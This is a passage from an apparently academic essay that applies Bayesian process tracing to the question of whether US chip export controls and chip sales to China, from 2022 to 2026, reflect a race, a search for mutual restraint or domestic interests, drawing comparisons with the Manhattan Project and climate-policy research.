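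Testimony for the Soviet explanation needs more care because it is retrospective. At a security hearing in 1954, Groves said that within about two weeks of taking over the project in 1942, he had regarded Russia as the enemy and run the project on that basis. Rotblat remembered Groves saying something similar over dinner in March 1944. Groves also had reason to appear far-sighted when he testified at the height of the Cold War. Even if he did think this way in 1942, that would not show that Roosevelt did.

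By late 1944 the government had already paid for most of the project, so its decision to continue after learning that Germany was out of the race doesn't rule out fear of Germany as the real motive for starting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bomb is worth 10 to leaders if Germany might build one and 3 if it cannot, and that the whole project costs 8. They would start it only because of Germany. If they have spent 6 when they learn that Germany is out of the race, finishing costs another 2 and gives them a bomb worth 3, so they finish even though fear of Germany no longer plays any part in the decision.

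The case is also an imperfect guide to the assurance hypothesis. Mutual restraint was never an option, because Germany had not agreed to hold back and the two countries were already at war. The case does test the belief that a race will end once the rival turns out to be far behind. This race continued after that point, as did the American build-up after the missile gap proved to be false. An AI programme with military and commercial uses could likewise outlast its original rival.

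### Climate policy and the free-rider model

Many scholars treat climate change as a collective action problem, in which each country would like others to cut emissions without cutting its own. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, used quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites to test whether governments behave this way. They concluded that the evidence was weak for such an influential theory, and that conflict between winners and losers within each country explains climate policy better. This closely resembles the question of whether a government making AI decisions is responding to its rival or to its own firms and agencies.

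Their argument relied on two predictions. If fear of free-riding is what holds countries back, governments should match each other's climate policies, and should do little without a treaty that punishes countries that cheat. Fairfield and Charman (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, took three pieces of evidence from the article and asked how surprising each would be if collective action problems explained climate policy, and how surprising it would be if domestic politics did.

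Many countries passed climate laws without a binding treaty, and kept doing so after the United States abandoned the 1997 Kyoto Protocol in 2001. Fairfield and Charman judge this to be fairly strong evidence that domestic politics explains climate policy, since American free-riding should have discouraged other countries if concern about free-riding drove their decisions. They would want to know how many countries acted before judging the strength of the evidence more precisely.

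The next piece of evidence instead favours collective action. John Howard's conservative government in Australia refused to ratify Kyoto and cited the American absence. A government worried about free-riders would give that reason, but a pro-business government could give it too, or could complain about energy prices. Since a government driven by domestic politics would have several excuses to choose from, this one favours collective action weakly to moderately. If such a government would choose it 25% of the time, as one of four equally good excuses, and a government worried about free-riders would choose it 75% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 3, or about 5 dB. An official who justifies an AI programme by pointing to China provides evidence of about the same strength.

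In 2007 Labor won power in Australia after promising to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, and it did so although the United States was still outside the treaty. Fairfield and Charman count this as strong evidence for domestic politics, because the party in office had changed while US behaviour had not. Starting from even odds, they end up strongly favouring domestic politics, so they agree with Aklin and Mildenberger on this evidence.

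The strongest objection comes from Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), who argue in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* that standard collective action models imply neither of the predictions tested, which would make the original tests uninformative.

A small example shows how this is possible. Ten identical countries each gain 1 from every tonne of emissions that any of them cuts, and cutting q tonnes costs a country q²/2. The next tonne therefore costs q, so a country acting alone stops at q = 1. The countries would do best together if each cut 10 tonnes, because every tonne benefits all ten. Free-riding is severe, yet each country still cuts 1 tonne without a treaty. If one drops out, the others keep cutting 1 tonne each because their own costs and benefits have not changed.

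This model therefore predicts both unilateral action and indifference to an American withdrawal. Fairfield and Charman avoid part of the problem by writing their own version of the collective action hypothesis, in which countries tend to reciprocate. Their conclusion holds for that version but may not hold for the formal model. Even the Labor government's decision is less striking than it looks, because Kyoto allowed Australia to emit 8% more than it had in 1990.

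In *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) answered the criticism and described their approach as Bayesian. Fairfield and Charman disagree with that description because the original article sorted evidence by whether it was consistent with each theory, without comparing how likely the evidence was under each.

A better test would begin with something the formal model does predict. In *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022) use a model to show that if free-riding were the main reason for lax policies, country size should have a pronounced effect, because a larger country keeps more of the benefit from its own cuts. In the ten-country example, a country that gained 3 from each tonne cut would cut 3 tonnes instead of 1.

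### Oil companies and a carbon price

Fairfield and Charman also re-examined a 2020 article by Irja Vormedal and colleagues on why large oil companies came to support a price on carbon. The companies may have been accommodating regulators by accepting a mild policy to avoid a harsher one, or they may have wanted a competitive advantage, because a carbon price hurts coal more than the natural gas they sell. Vormedal and colleagues favoured the second explanation.

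Based on earlier research, Fairfield and Charman set prior odds of about 4 to 1 (6 dB) in favor of accommodation. They then weighed all the evidence that the article treated as important, along with any other evidence in it that they thought mattered.

| Evidence | Favours | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Five European companies asked for a carbon price before the Paris climate meeting of 2015 and mentioned their growing share of gas | Competitive advantage | 4 dB |
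| Exxon and Chevron urged President Trump to stay in the Paris Agreement in 2017 | Competitive advantage | 3 dB |
| Four companies backed a US carbon tax that would replace federal rules and, at first, protect them from climate lawsuits | Accommodation | 12 dB |
| Companies told investors that they expected gas to replace coal, and one linked this to a higher carbon price | Competitive advantage | 7 dB |

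The evidence for competitive advantage comes to 14 dB, against 12 dB for accommodation. The 2 dB difference lowers the probability of accommodation only from about 80% to 72%, so Fairfield and Charman still lean towards it, mostly because they considered it more likely at the start.

The result depends heavily on the carbon tax evidence. Fairfield and Charman reason that companies seeking protection from something worse would insist on the lawsuit waiver, while companies seeking an edge over coal would merely welcome it. A reader who gave this evidence 6 dB instead of 12 would put the probability of competitive advantage at 61%. Fairfield and Charman admit that the evidence's weight depends on whether the accommodation hypothesis covers existing regulations or only future threats, so part of the disagreement is about what that hypothesis means.

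Checking the sources also mattered. Vormedal and colleagues implied that Exxon's letter to Trump said the Paris Agreement could boost gas. That would have been better evidence for competitive advantage, but Fairfield and Charman could not find the remark in the sources the article cited.

Even so, Vormedal and colleagues had done more than most by comparing two explanations. Fairfield and Charman identified 56 relevant articles published since 2015 in two leading journals of environmental politics, and only 10 made some effort to evaluate rival explanations against concrete evidence. Three of the 10 dismissed the alternatives almost immediately, and none assessed which explanation made the evidence more likely. The sample covers only two journals in one field, but there is little reason to expect writing on AI races, much of it commentary produced more quickly, to do better.

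### Designing a test for an AI race

The climate dispute suggests that researchers should work out a model's predictions from its payoffs before reading the case records. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a state races whatever its rival does, so the model gives no reason for one state to speed up soon after the other. Such matching moves fit a stag hunt better, or a repeated game in which governments punish each other, though people often treat them as the mark of a prisoner's dilemma.

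The audience-cost debate is a reason to look for proposals that leaders dropped before making them public. Leaders who expect a rival to reject a pause, or voters to punish them for suggesting one, will probably never offer it. A list of public offers would then be empty, even if both governments wanted restraint. Drafts and records of internal meetings are more useful, especially if they show who dropped the idea and why.

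For a programme already under way, researchers should explain the decision to start separately from the decision to continue. They need to know how much money was left to spend when the news about the rival arrived, which officials heard it and whether they believed it. A government reveals little about its motives by finishing an almost completed computing centre after its rival drops out. Starting another centre would be stronger evidence, though the new centre may have a different purpose.

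Some files will not support any conclusion, and a general disclaimer is a poor way to tell readers that. Lorentzen and colleagues point out that Slantchev began a chapter on the Korean War by saying he was sceptical of both supporting and disconfirming evidence, then claimed that the chapter challenged existing interpretations. Fairfield and Charman's treatment of the oil companies is more useful because readers can see how little the evidence changed the odds and which item mattered most.

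## Documents and insider accounts: the US chip controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the United States began to require licences for exporting to China the advanced chips used to train AI systems and the equipment used to make those chips. Officials gave reasons for the rule in its text and in speeches, and some have talked about their China policy since leaving office. A researcher can therefore try the tests described earlier on a real AI decision, though only with evidence that officials chose to make public.

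### What the rule did

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, issued the rule. According to Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023), the rule blocked top-end chips, such as Nvidia's A100, and chipmaking tools. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts that it also applied outside the United States and drew in Japan and the Netherlands, though both were unwilling.

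Until October 2022, US policy had depended mostly on who was buying. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) gives the example of a 1996 reform of computer exports. Without a licence, American firms could sell computers performing up to 7 billion operations per second to civilian buyers in China, but only up to 2 billion to military buyers. A 2007 rule kept the principle of approving exports for civilian use while generally denying those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. In practice, this was permissive. By one estimate, $22.6 billion of US exports to China in 2020 involved controlled dual-use technology, and 97.9% of those exports went without a licence.

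The October 2022 rule covered ordinary commercial chips going to China, whoever the buyer was. Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, two export control experts whom Kot quotes, thought it reflected a belief that China's ability to make advanced chips was dangerous regardless of how the chips were used.

An export control slows the rival down, which is not an option in the games described earlier, where a state can only hold back or race. Leaders who want a lead have a reason to do this, but so do leaders who would prefer mutual restraint and don't trust the rival, because a slower rival can do less damage by cheating. The two kinds of leader should differ in what they would accept for lifting the controls. Under the assurance hypothesis, officials would be willing to trade them for verifiable limits on Chinese AI, while under the racing hypothesis they would want to keep them even if China stopped.

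### What officials said at the time

The Commerce Department defended the rule by saying that China could use the restricted technology to produce advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make faster and more accurate military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. In November 2022 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the United States was not seeking to decouple from China. The following April the treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, said the controls were not meant to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation. Critics didn't believe these statements. The analyst Jon Bateman argued that the economic costs to China would be far out of proportion to the military concerns, and that the controls openly blocked its path to becoming an advanced economic peer.

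Settling that dispute would not show which game American leaders thought they were playing. A government could want a permanent lead in military AI without wanting to hold back the rest of China's economy, or it could impose broad economic controls out of fear. The denials are close to worthless as evidence because an administration that did want to contain China would also have made them, if only to keep its allies' support.

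A speech from three weeks before the rule is more informative. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a technology summit on September 16 that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", which required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

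This fits the racing hypothesis well, because a government that only feared falling behind could have been content with the safe margin of a couple of generations. Sullivan also praised the technology restrictions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine, and said they had shown that export controls could be a strategic asset for imposing costs on adversaries as well as a preventative tool. That sounds like a government using controls to gain something, although his example was a country at war.

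The speech can be read as fitting the assurance model. Leaders who have given up on checking what a rival is doing may decide that no fixed margin is safe, and Sullivan did say that the strategic environment had changed. He also described a competitor determined to overtake the United States and willing to spend almost without limit. Leaders who believe that of a rival would race even in a stag hunt. Sullivan did not say in the speech what the United States would do if China accepted limits, which is what a researcher most needs to know.

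Sullivan also had a reason to talk about leads because he was asking Congress to fund basic scientific research, which the recent CHIPS and Science Act had authorised but not funded. He listed biotechnology and clean energy alongside computing as the technologies that would matter most, and AI was only one item under computing. The lead he called for was in chips. He gave the speech more than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so reading it as a statement about the race to superintelligence may be hindsight.

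The order of events limits how much the speech can explain. By September 1 the government had already restricted sales of high-end AI chips by Nvidia and AMD, as *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, recounts. The partial disclosure caused weeks of confusion and criticism. Sullivan spoke after part of the policy was in place, so he may have been giving the reasons for the decision or answering its critics. In CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a columnist described some of the speech as well worn and some of it as new. On September 30 Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, discussed competition with China in a public conversation transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Global China* (2022). By October 7 officials had had five weeks to work out how to explain the policy.

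### Chips that could go to either army or office

Kot's master's thesis at Oxford applies process tracing to the security dilemma in AI, in which one state's efforts to protect itself can make another less safe. Kot's main idea is dual-use distinguishability, or how easily a state can tell whether another is using a technology for civilian or military ends. Kot argues that distinguishability depends on the country as well as the technology, since American officials worry far less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress. Earlier writers had treated it as a property of the technology.

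Kot's thesis tests the hypotheses that US controls are stricter the more closely American officials think China's civilian and military industries are integrated, and the more they think Chinese firms have to serve the state. For evidence on China, Kot relies mainly on English-language research, because the aim is to find out what American analysts believed. For US policy, Kot uses Hugo Meijer's book *Trading with the Enemy*, which draws on official documents, congressional debates and interviews. Kot also uses the Entity List, a US register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not freely send American technology. Kot collected the listings with a web-scraping tool and used a language model to sort them by the official reason for each listing.

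The broad history fits the theory. The United States kept a near-total embargo on Mao's China, relaxed it as China opened its economy, and tightened controls again after Xi Jinping made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy. The 1980s fit less well. The United States sold China military equipment outright in those years because both countries opposed the Soviet Union, so it hardly mattered whether a computer went to a military or a civilian user. Kot accepts this and argues that distinguishability became important only when military relations soured around 1989.

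Kot counts how many Chinese organisations were on the US government's Entity List shortly before the government added the telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, and how many were on it in March 2025.

| Official reason | May 2019 | March 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military end-use in China | 132 | 712 | 580 |
| Diversion to Russia | 2 | 132 | 130 |
| Other diversion | 48 | 139 | 91 |
| Human rights | 0 | 76 | 76 |
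| Total | 182 | 1,059 | 877 |

Military listings rose more than fivefold and made up 66% of the increase. Kot infers that officials came to see the problem as country-wide and turned to country-wide rules. However, the military share of the list fell from 73% to 67%, because listings for other reasons grew even faster. The government seems to have become readier to list Chinese organisations for almost any reason, and general hostility would also produce that pattern. Kot found the phrase "military-civil fusion" in the justifications for only 175 Chinese companies, though officials may have had it in mind when they wrote "military modernization", which appears for at least 471. The increase also runs to 2025, so some of the listings came after the October 2022 rule and can't have helped to cause it.

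Kot's measure of threat perception has a bigger problem. In the theory, blurred lines between civilian and military industry alarm American officials, and the alarm leads to stricter controls. But Kot uses the strictness of the controls to measure the alarm, so tighter controls can't also be evidence that the alarm had an effect. The Huawei listing shows that controls can tighten for other reasons. The government mainly cited violations of sanctions on Iran, and Kot notes that pressure on China in trade talks also influenced the decision. Under Kot's measure, a listing made for bargaining purposes would count as increased fear of the Chinese army.

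Kot acknowledges that American hostility might cause both the strict controls and the belief that Chinese firms are arms of the state, in which case distinguishability would have no independent effect. The Korean War embargo seems to fit this pattern. Kot suggests comparing two periods with equal hostility and different distinguishability, but doubts that such a pair exists, and proposes that the two perceptions partly constitute each other. That may be true, but it makes the hypotheses harder to test. Dated intelligence assessments of Chinese firms from before the rule would help more, especially if they showed that officials changed their minds about the firms before they changed their minds about China.

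Kot concedes that the thesis also leaves out how China sees the United States. It therefore establishes at most one side of a security dilemma. Kot thinks Chinese strategists have long regarded American civilian and military industry as closely integrated, and in some respects as a model. If so, each side may see the other's civilian AI as a military programme.

Even if both of Kot's hypotheses are right, they don't distinguish the racing model from the assurance model. An official who can't tell whether a computer in China is used in an office or a weapons laboratory has a reason to restrict both uses, whether that official wants a lead or would settle for mutual restraint. The hypotheses matter mainly for verification, because promises to limit only military AI will not reassure American officials who believe that nobody can distinguish civilian from military AI in China.

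### Firms, Congress and think tanks

A domestic explanation needs a group that benefited from the controls. Chip designers are unlikely to be that group, since the controls took away customers. The Cairo Review estimates that the whole series of controls cost chip and equipment companies hundreds of billions of dollars, and names Nvidia, AMD and Intel among the losers. The estimate comes from a critic, but the controls clearly cost these companies money. A late 2024 article from the Carnegie Endowment, drawing on dozens of interviews, also found American chipmakers sceptical of wider hardware controls or openly opposed to them. Support came mostly from national security officials and from analysts who expected AI to become much more powerful soon.

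AI developers are better candidates, because chip controls hold back their Chinese competitors. The Cairo Review essay describes OpenAI and Anthropic as drivers of the policy and notes that in March 2025 Anthropic asked the government to keep strict controls. But the lobbying it describes dates from 2024 and 2025. To show that these firms helped produce the 2022 rule, researchers would have to find requests from before September of that year.

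Politicians also stood to gain from the controls, which came out a month before the midterm elections. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that both parties in Congress welcomed them and that Republicans wanted more. An electoral explanation therefore passes an easy hoop test, since a president would be unlikely to impose an unpopular rule to win votes. But this evidence falls well short of showing that the White House acted to win votes, and praise after a decision is weaker evidence of motive than pressure before it.

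The Cairo Review essay offers another explanation, the influence of AI safety researchers. They had argued that governments could control AI by controlling computing power, and around 2021 and 2022 some of them began to think of China as the main target. According to the essay, former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, took such ideas into the White House and the Commerce Department and heavily influenced Sullivan. The essay cites no memo or meeting as evidence, but the claim is plausible, and a researcher could check it by comparing the centre's publications with drafts of the rule. Such influence would also explain why officials chose to restrict chips better than it would explain why they wanted a lead. They may have already wanted one and learned from researchers that restricting chips was the way to get it.

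### Keeping control of private experts

Some domestic explanations do not depend on lobbying. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) traces how the US government has managed the private experts it depends on for autonomous weapons, which can operate without continuous human control. A government wants highly skilled experts, but they are hard to control, and strict control tends to make them less useful. Johansen and Kruck argue that officials choose among four arrangements based on how fast the technology is changing and how intense the competition with other states is.

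| | Moderate technological change | Strong technological change |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate competition | Build capacity jointly with firms | Rely on voluntary codes |
| Strong competition | Build capacity inside the state | Impose binding rules and penalties |

They find that the United States has gone through all four over the past decades, from joint capacity to binding rules, and that their theory explains this better than accounts based on institutions or domestic politics. They were testing their own theory, so it would help if someone else examined the same evidence.

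The October 2022 rule looks like the theory's fourth arrangement, though chip exports were not its original case. The government could not make its own AI chips, so it had to leave the work to Nvidia and AMD and restrict where they could sell. On this account, the immediate problem was American companies whose commercial interests conflicted with national policy. The files should therefore contain more about what the companies might sell and how to stop them than about what China intended. A researcher could learn from such files why the policy took the form of a rule for firms, but not whether officials would have dropped the rule in return for Chinese restraint, because the theory holds that intense competition can come from either ambition or fear.

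### What former officials remember

For a Carnegie Endowment (2026) report, Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden administration officials about China policy. They conclude that the objective was "not dominance, but competitive coexistence". They write that the officials accepted that the Chinese Communist Party would stay in power and that neither country could defeat the other without catastrophic consequences. Sullivan gave a similar account on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution after leaving office. He said the plan had been to "compete like hell" while managing the competition so that it did not become a conflict.

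Coexistence, as Chivvis and Hsia describe it, meant keeping American advantages while avoiding war. A government can want that and also want the largest lead it can get, so the goal of coexistence does not contradict the September 2022 speech and is weaker evidence for assurance than it first appears. Neither account includes a statement that the United States would have slowed its AI development if China had done the same.

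Hindsight is also likely to have affected both. Sullivan was describing the second half of Biden's term, which began after the rule. Chivvis and Hsia say that diplomacy foundered in the first two years, when Biden often described the relationship as a struggle between democracy and autocracy. They say a regular private channel between Sullivan and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, opened only in May 2023. An official who spent 2023 and 2024 trying to calm relations may sincerely remember that as the aim from the start.

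Former officials also want credit for their work, and Chivvis and Hsia warn of possible "self-aggrandizements". They checked the interviews against reporting from the time. Their report is still largely favourable, and they call the management of relations with China the most significant foreign policy achievement of Biden's presidency. Their criticisms are therefore more persuasive than their praise. One is that the administration's military strategy leaned towards maximising capability without deciding how much was enough. They were judging military policy, but the criticism also fairly describes "as large of a lead as possible".

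Officials' later jobs can shape their memories. Chhabra went on to lead national security policy at Anthropic, which supports strict chip controls. If he now described the 2022 rule as farsighted, he would be defending both his old decision and his new employer's position. That account could be accurate, but a researcher would expect him to give it even if it weren't, and so should assign it a likelihood ratio near 1.

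Finally, the 33 former officials' accounts are not independent. The officials worked in one administration, whose motto for its China policy was "competition, not conflict", and they have had years to read each other's interviews. Chivvis and Hsia thank Sullivan and Chhabra for their support, so the report and the podcast may partly record the same person's views. Even speeches from the time have several authors. When Sullivan presented the National Security Strategy about a week after the rule, he credited three colleagues with putting it together.

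Interviewers would get better evidence by asking about things that officials have no reason to embellish, such as which performance limits the first draft contained or who asked for a delay. The strongest evidence would be admissions against interest, like the Chilean deputy's in Fairfield's study. For example, an official's statement that colleagues had dismissed a Chinese proposal without reading it would be hard to discount.

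### Weighing the evidence

The table applies the earlier tests to six pieces of evidence. The ranges are rough judgements made for this exercise, not taken from the works cited. The last column is calculated by dividing one of the previous two columns by the other. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis named first. "Domestic interests" means that the rule would have been much the same even if security officials had cared little about China.

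| Evidence | Test | Racing to assurance | Racing to domestic interests | Assurance to domestic interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan called for the largest possible lead | Straw in the wind, leaning towards a smoking gun for racing | 1.5 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 0.25 to 1.3 |
| The rule covered commercial chips for all of China | Easy hoop test for racing and assurance, passed | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
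| The rule cost American chip designers sales | Hoop test for lobbying by chip designers, failed | 1 | 1.5 to 4 | 1.5 to 4 |
| Both parties in Congress supported the controls | Easy hoop test for an electoral motive, passed | 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| The private channel to Beijing opened only in 2023 | Straw in the wind against assurance | 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Former officials recall seeking coexistence | Straw in the wind for assurance | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
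| All six | | 0.75 to 8 | 0.75 to 13 | 0.09 to 17 |

The likelihood ratio for the cost to chip designers has a range because it depends on what a reader means by domestic interests. Suppose that racing leaders would accept this cost with probability 0.6, that agencies or politicians pursuing their own interests would do so just as readily, and that lobbying by chip designers would produce such a rule with probability only 0.05. If lobbying by chip designers makes up half of domestic interests, the average probability under the domestic explanation is 0.325 and the ratio is about 1.8. If it makes up four-fifths, the ratio is about 3.8. Few people who know the industry would put the share that high, so the evidence counts mainly against the chip-designer version of the domestic explanation.

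The channel's late opening is only weak evidence that leaders were not looking for a deal, because the administration had wanted a channel from the beginning. Chivvis and Hsia report that allies' alarm after Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 led Biden to push for it at his summit with Xi that November. A Chinese balloon's flight over the United States then delayed it, along with friction over arms sales to Taiwan and technology export controls. The channel was meant to prevent crises, not to limit AI. Leaders who wanted mutual restraint would still have needed some way to propose it, so the lack of a channel in October 2022 is slightly more likely if they were not looking for a deal.

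If we take the geometric mean of each range and treat the six items as independent, the evidence favours racing over assurance by about 2.4 to 1 and over domestic interests by about 3.1 to 1. With equal priors, racing then has a probability of 58%. That probability falls to 27% if we use the value in every range least favourable to racing, and rises to 83% if we use the most favourable. The two middle estimates equal about 4 and 5 decibels, far below the 30 that Fairfield and Charman suggest for decisive evidence.

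The lean towards racing comes almost entirely from one sentence in Sullivan's speech. For a reader who thinks a mistrustful government would have said the same thing, the first range becomes 1 and the table favours neither racing nor assurance. The table also leaves out combinations of explanations, which are plausible. Officials may have wanted a lead, known that Congress would welcome the controls, and chosen chips because researchers had told them chips would work.

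One private document could outweigh all of this evidence. The invented minute described earlier, in which leaders said they would accept a pause if somebody could check the rival's compliance, favoured assurance over racing by 15 to 1. If a minute that strong turned up in the files on the October 2022 rule, the odds would shift from 2.4 to 1 for racing to about 6 to 1 for assurance.

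## Conduct and timing: chip sales and US–China talks, 2023 to 2026

No minute like that is public, but much of what the two governments have licensed, sold and signed since 2023 is, and so are the dates. Actions have some advantages over speeches as evidence. They usually require a government to give something up, so leaders are less likely to take them just for show, and a researcher who knows the dates can rule out any cause that came after the action. But a government can take the same action for different reasons. It might let a company sell chips to a rival to please the company, raise money, get something in a trade deal or discourage the rival from making its own chips.

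Conduct is also evidence only about the actors who were free to choose it. If Chinese companies receive few American chips, Washington may have refused licences, the seller may have limited its sales, or Beijing may have told the companies not to buy.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with the Biden administration's limits. It was far from Nvidia's best chip, but it was good at inference, or running trained AI models. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned its export. According to The Cairo Review, the government saw the H20 as the last chokepoint in AI hardware.

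In July the administration reversed the ban. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that America was better off if China depended on US-designed chips than if it had none. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then said on television that the aim was to sell enough chips for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". In August President Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue.

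Dates need checking even for events this recent. Phenomenal World writes that the Commerce Department rescinded Biden's restrictions and later blocked the H20. But The Cairo Review dates the withdrawal of Biden's framework for worldwide chip exports to mid-May, after the block. A researcher who relied on the first account would conclude that the government loosened its controls and then tightened them, when it had tightened them first.

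In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes the rule that followed in January 2026. The Commerce Department would now review each export application individually instead of presuming denial. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and a third party in the United States had to test the chips. The government also charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

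Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that the administration turned down Nvidia's request to sell its next-generation Blackwell chips. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, so the policy resembled the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan had said in 2022 was no longer enough. In November 2026 Trump suggested that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

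Under one version of the racing hypothesis, which can be called racing by denial, a government that values its lead above all would not sell its rival the means to catch up. Huang's argument suggests another version, racing by dependence, in which leaders sell chips so that the rival never builds a strong chip industry of its own. Under the assurance hypothesis, leaders would offer chips in return for verifiable limits on Chinese AI. Under the domestic-interests hypothesis, they would do what suited Nvidia, its opponents or the treasury.

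| US decision | Racing by denial | Racing by dependence | Assurance | Domestic interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned the H20, April 2025 | Expected | Surprising | Possible, to have something to trade | Surprising if Nvidia had influence |
| Allowed the H20, July 2025 | Surprising | Expected | Expected only in return for limits on AI | Expected |
| Allowed the H200 with a cap and a fee | Surprising | Sales expected, cap and fee less so | Expected only in return for limits on AI | Expected, especially the fee |
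| Refused Blackwell sales | Expected | Somewhat surprising | Possible | Surprising if Nvidia had influence |

No model in the table fits every row. The assurance model fits poorly because none of the conditions that Financial Express lists for the H200 sales required China to limit its AI development or allow inspections of it. The sales were also of little use as the kind of reassurance Kydd describes, because a government with hostile aims could make the same profitable sales.

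Trade bargaining, which is not in the table, may also explain the chip decisions. China had restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and some critics of the H20 decision assumed that Trump wanted concessions in trade talks. Trump approved sales of the H200 after meeting Xi Jinping. If chips were used to bargain over tariffs and minerals, the decisions would show little about how either side ranked the outcomes of an AI race.

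### From licences to deliveries

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made public the licence applications for the H200 and a comparable chip from AMD. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that the companies had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to firms with Chinese ties, and that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, or about 26%, by May 11. The records label these chips "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

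Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia had delivered no H200s to China by May. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. In the quarter ending October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

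The number of chips behind the $2.4 billion is uncertain. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, it would be 96,000, or about 11% of the number approved. But Financial Express also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. At the same price, those would be worth $15 billion, several times Nvidia's reported sales. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sales yet, other firms may have brought them to Hong Kong, or the 600,000 figure may be wrong.

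The approvals are better evidence of American motives than the deliveries, because deliveries also depended on Nvidia and on Beijing, which was discouraging purchases. Officials who licensed almost 880,000 chips were apparently willing to let China have them. However, if they expected Beijing to reject most of the chips, they risked little by approving them.

The dates also make the approvals weaker evidence that officials ignored military risks. The committee stressed that some of the chips were for companies the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Four of these companies (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD) account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. But Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* points out that three of the four were not on the Pentagon's list when officials approved their licences. The Pentagon had added them in February, withdrawn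 them and relisted them only in June. Tencent, on the list since January 2025, was due to receive 150,000 chips, or 17% of the total. Still, the brief listing of the other three in February should have been a warning.

### One explanation for opposite decisions

Racing by denial explains the April ban on the H20, and racing by dependence explains the July reversal. If an analyst uses whichever version fits, no decision about chips could count against racing. The invented probabilities below show how much switching between versions exaggerates the evidence.

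| Hypothesis | Ban in April | Reversal in July, given the ban | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing by denial | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Racing by dependence | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Domestic interests | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Racing, using whichever version fits | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The stretched figure of 0.72 in the last row is far higher than either version of racing can justify. Suppose that before April the analyst thought denial four times as likely as dependence. The racing hypothesis as a whole then gives the two decisions a probability of 0.8 × 0.045 + 0.2 × 0.16, or 0.068, and the evidence favours domestic interests by about 2.6 to 1. With 0.72 instead, the evidence would favour racing by 4 to 1.

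Leaders can change their minds, so an analyst could add a third version, in which they believed in denial in April and dependence in July. This version should get the full 0.72, but its prior should be low because it requires a change of mind within three months. If it gets 5% of the prior for racing and the other two versions keep their 4 to 1 ratio, the probability under racing rises to about 0.10. The evidence still favours domestic interests, by 1.8 to 1.

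A change of mind would also need a cause between April and July. Phenomenal World points to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that the controls were not holding China back. But DeepSeek released it in January 2025, so officials already knew about it when they banned the H20. Huang's lobbying against the ban fits the dates better. When the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March, no major technology company proposed giving China access to leading American AI hardware. The dependence argument seems to have become prominent only after the ban threatened Nvidia's sales, as the domestic-interests hypothesis predicts.

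Trump may still have believed Huang and sold the chips to protect the American lead. That would make Trump a sincere racer whose beliefs came from a company with a great deal to gain. To test this, a researcher would want to know whether anyone in the government had checked Huang's claim before Trump acted on it.

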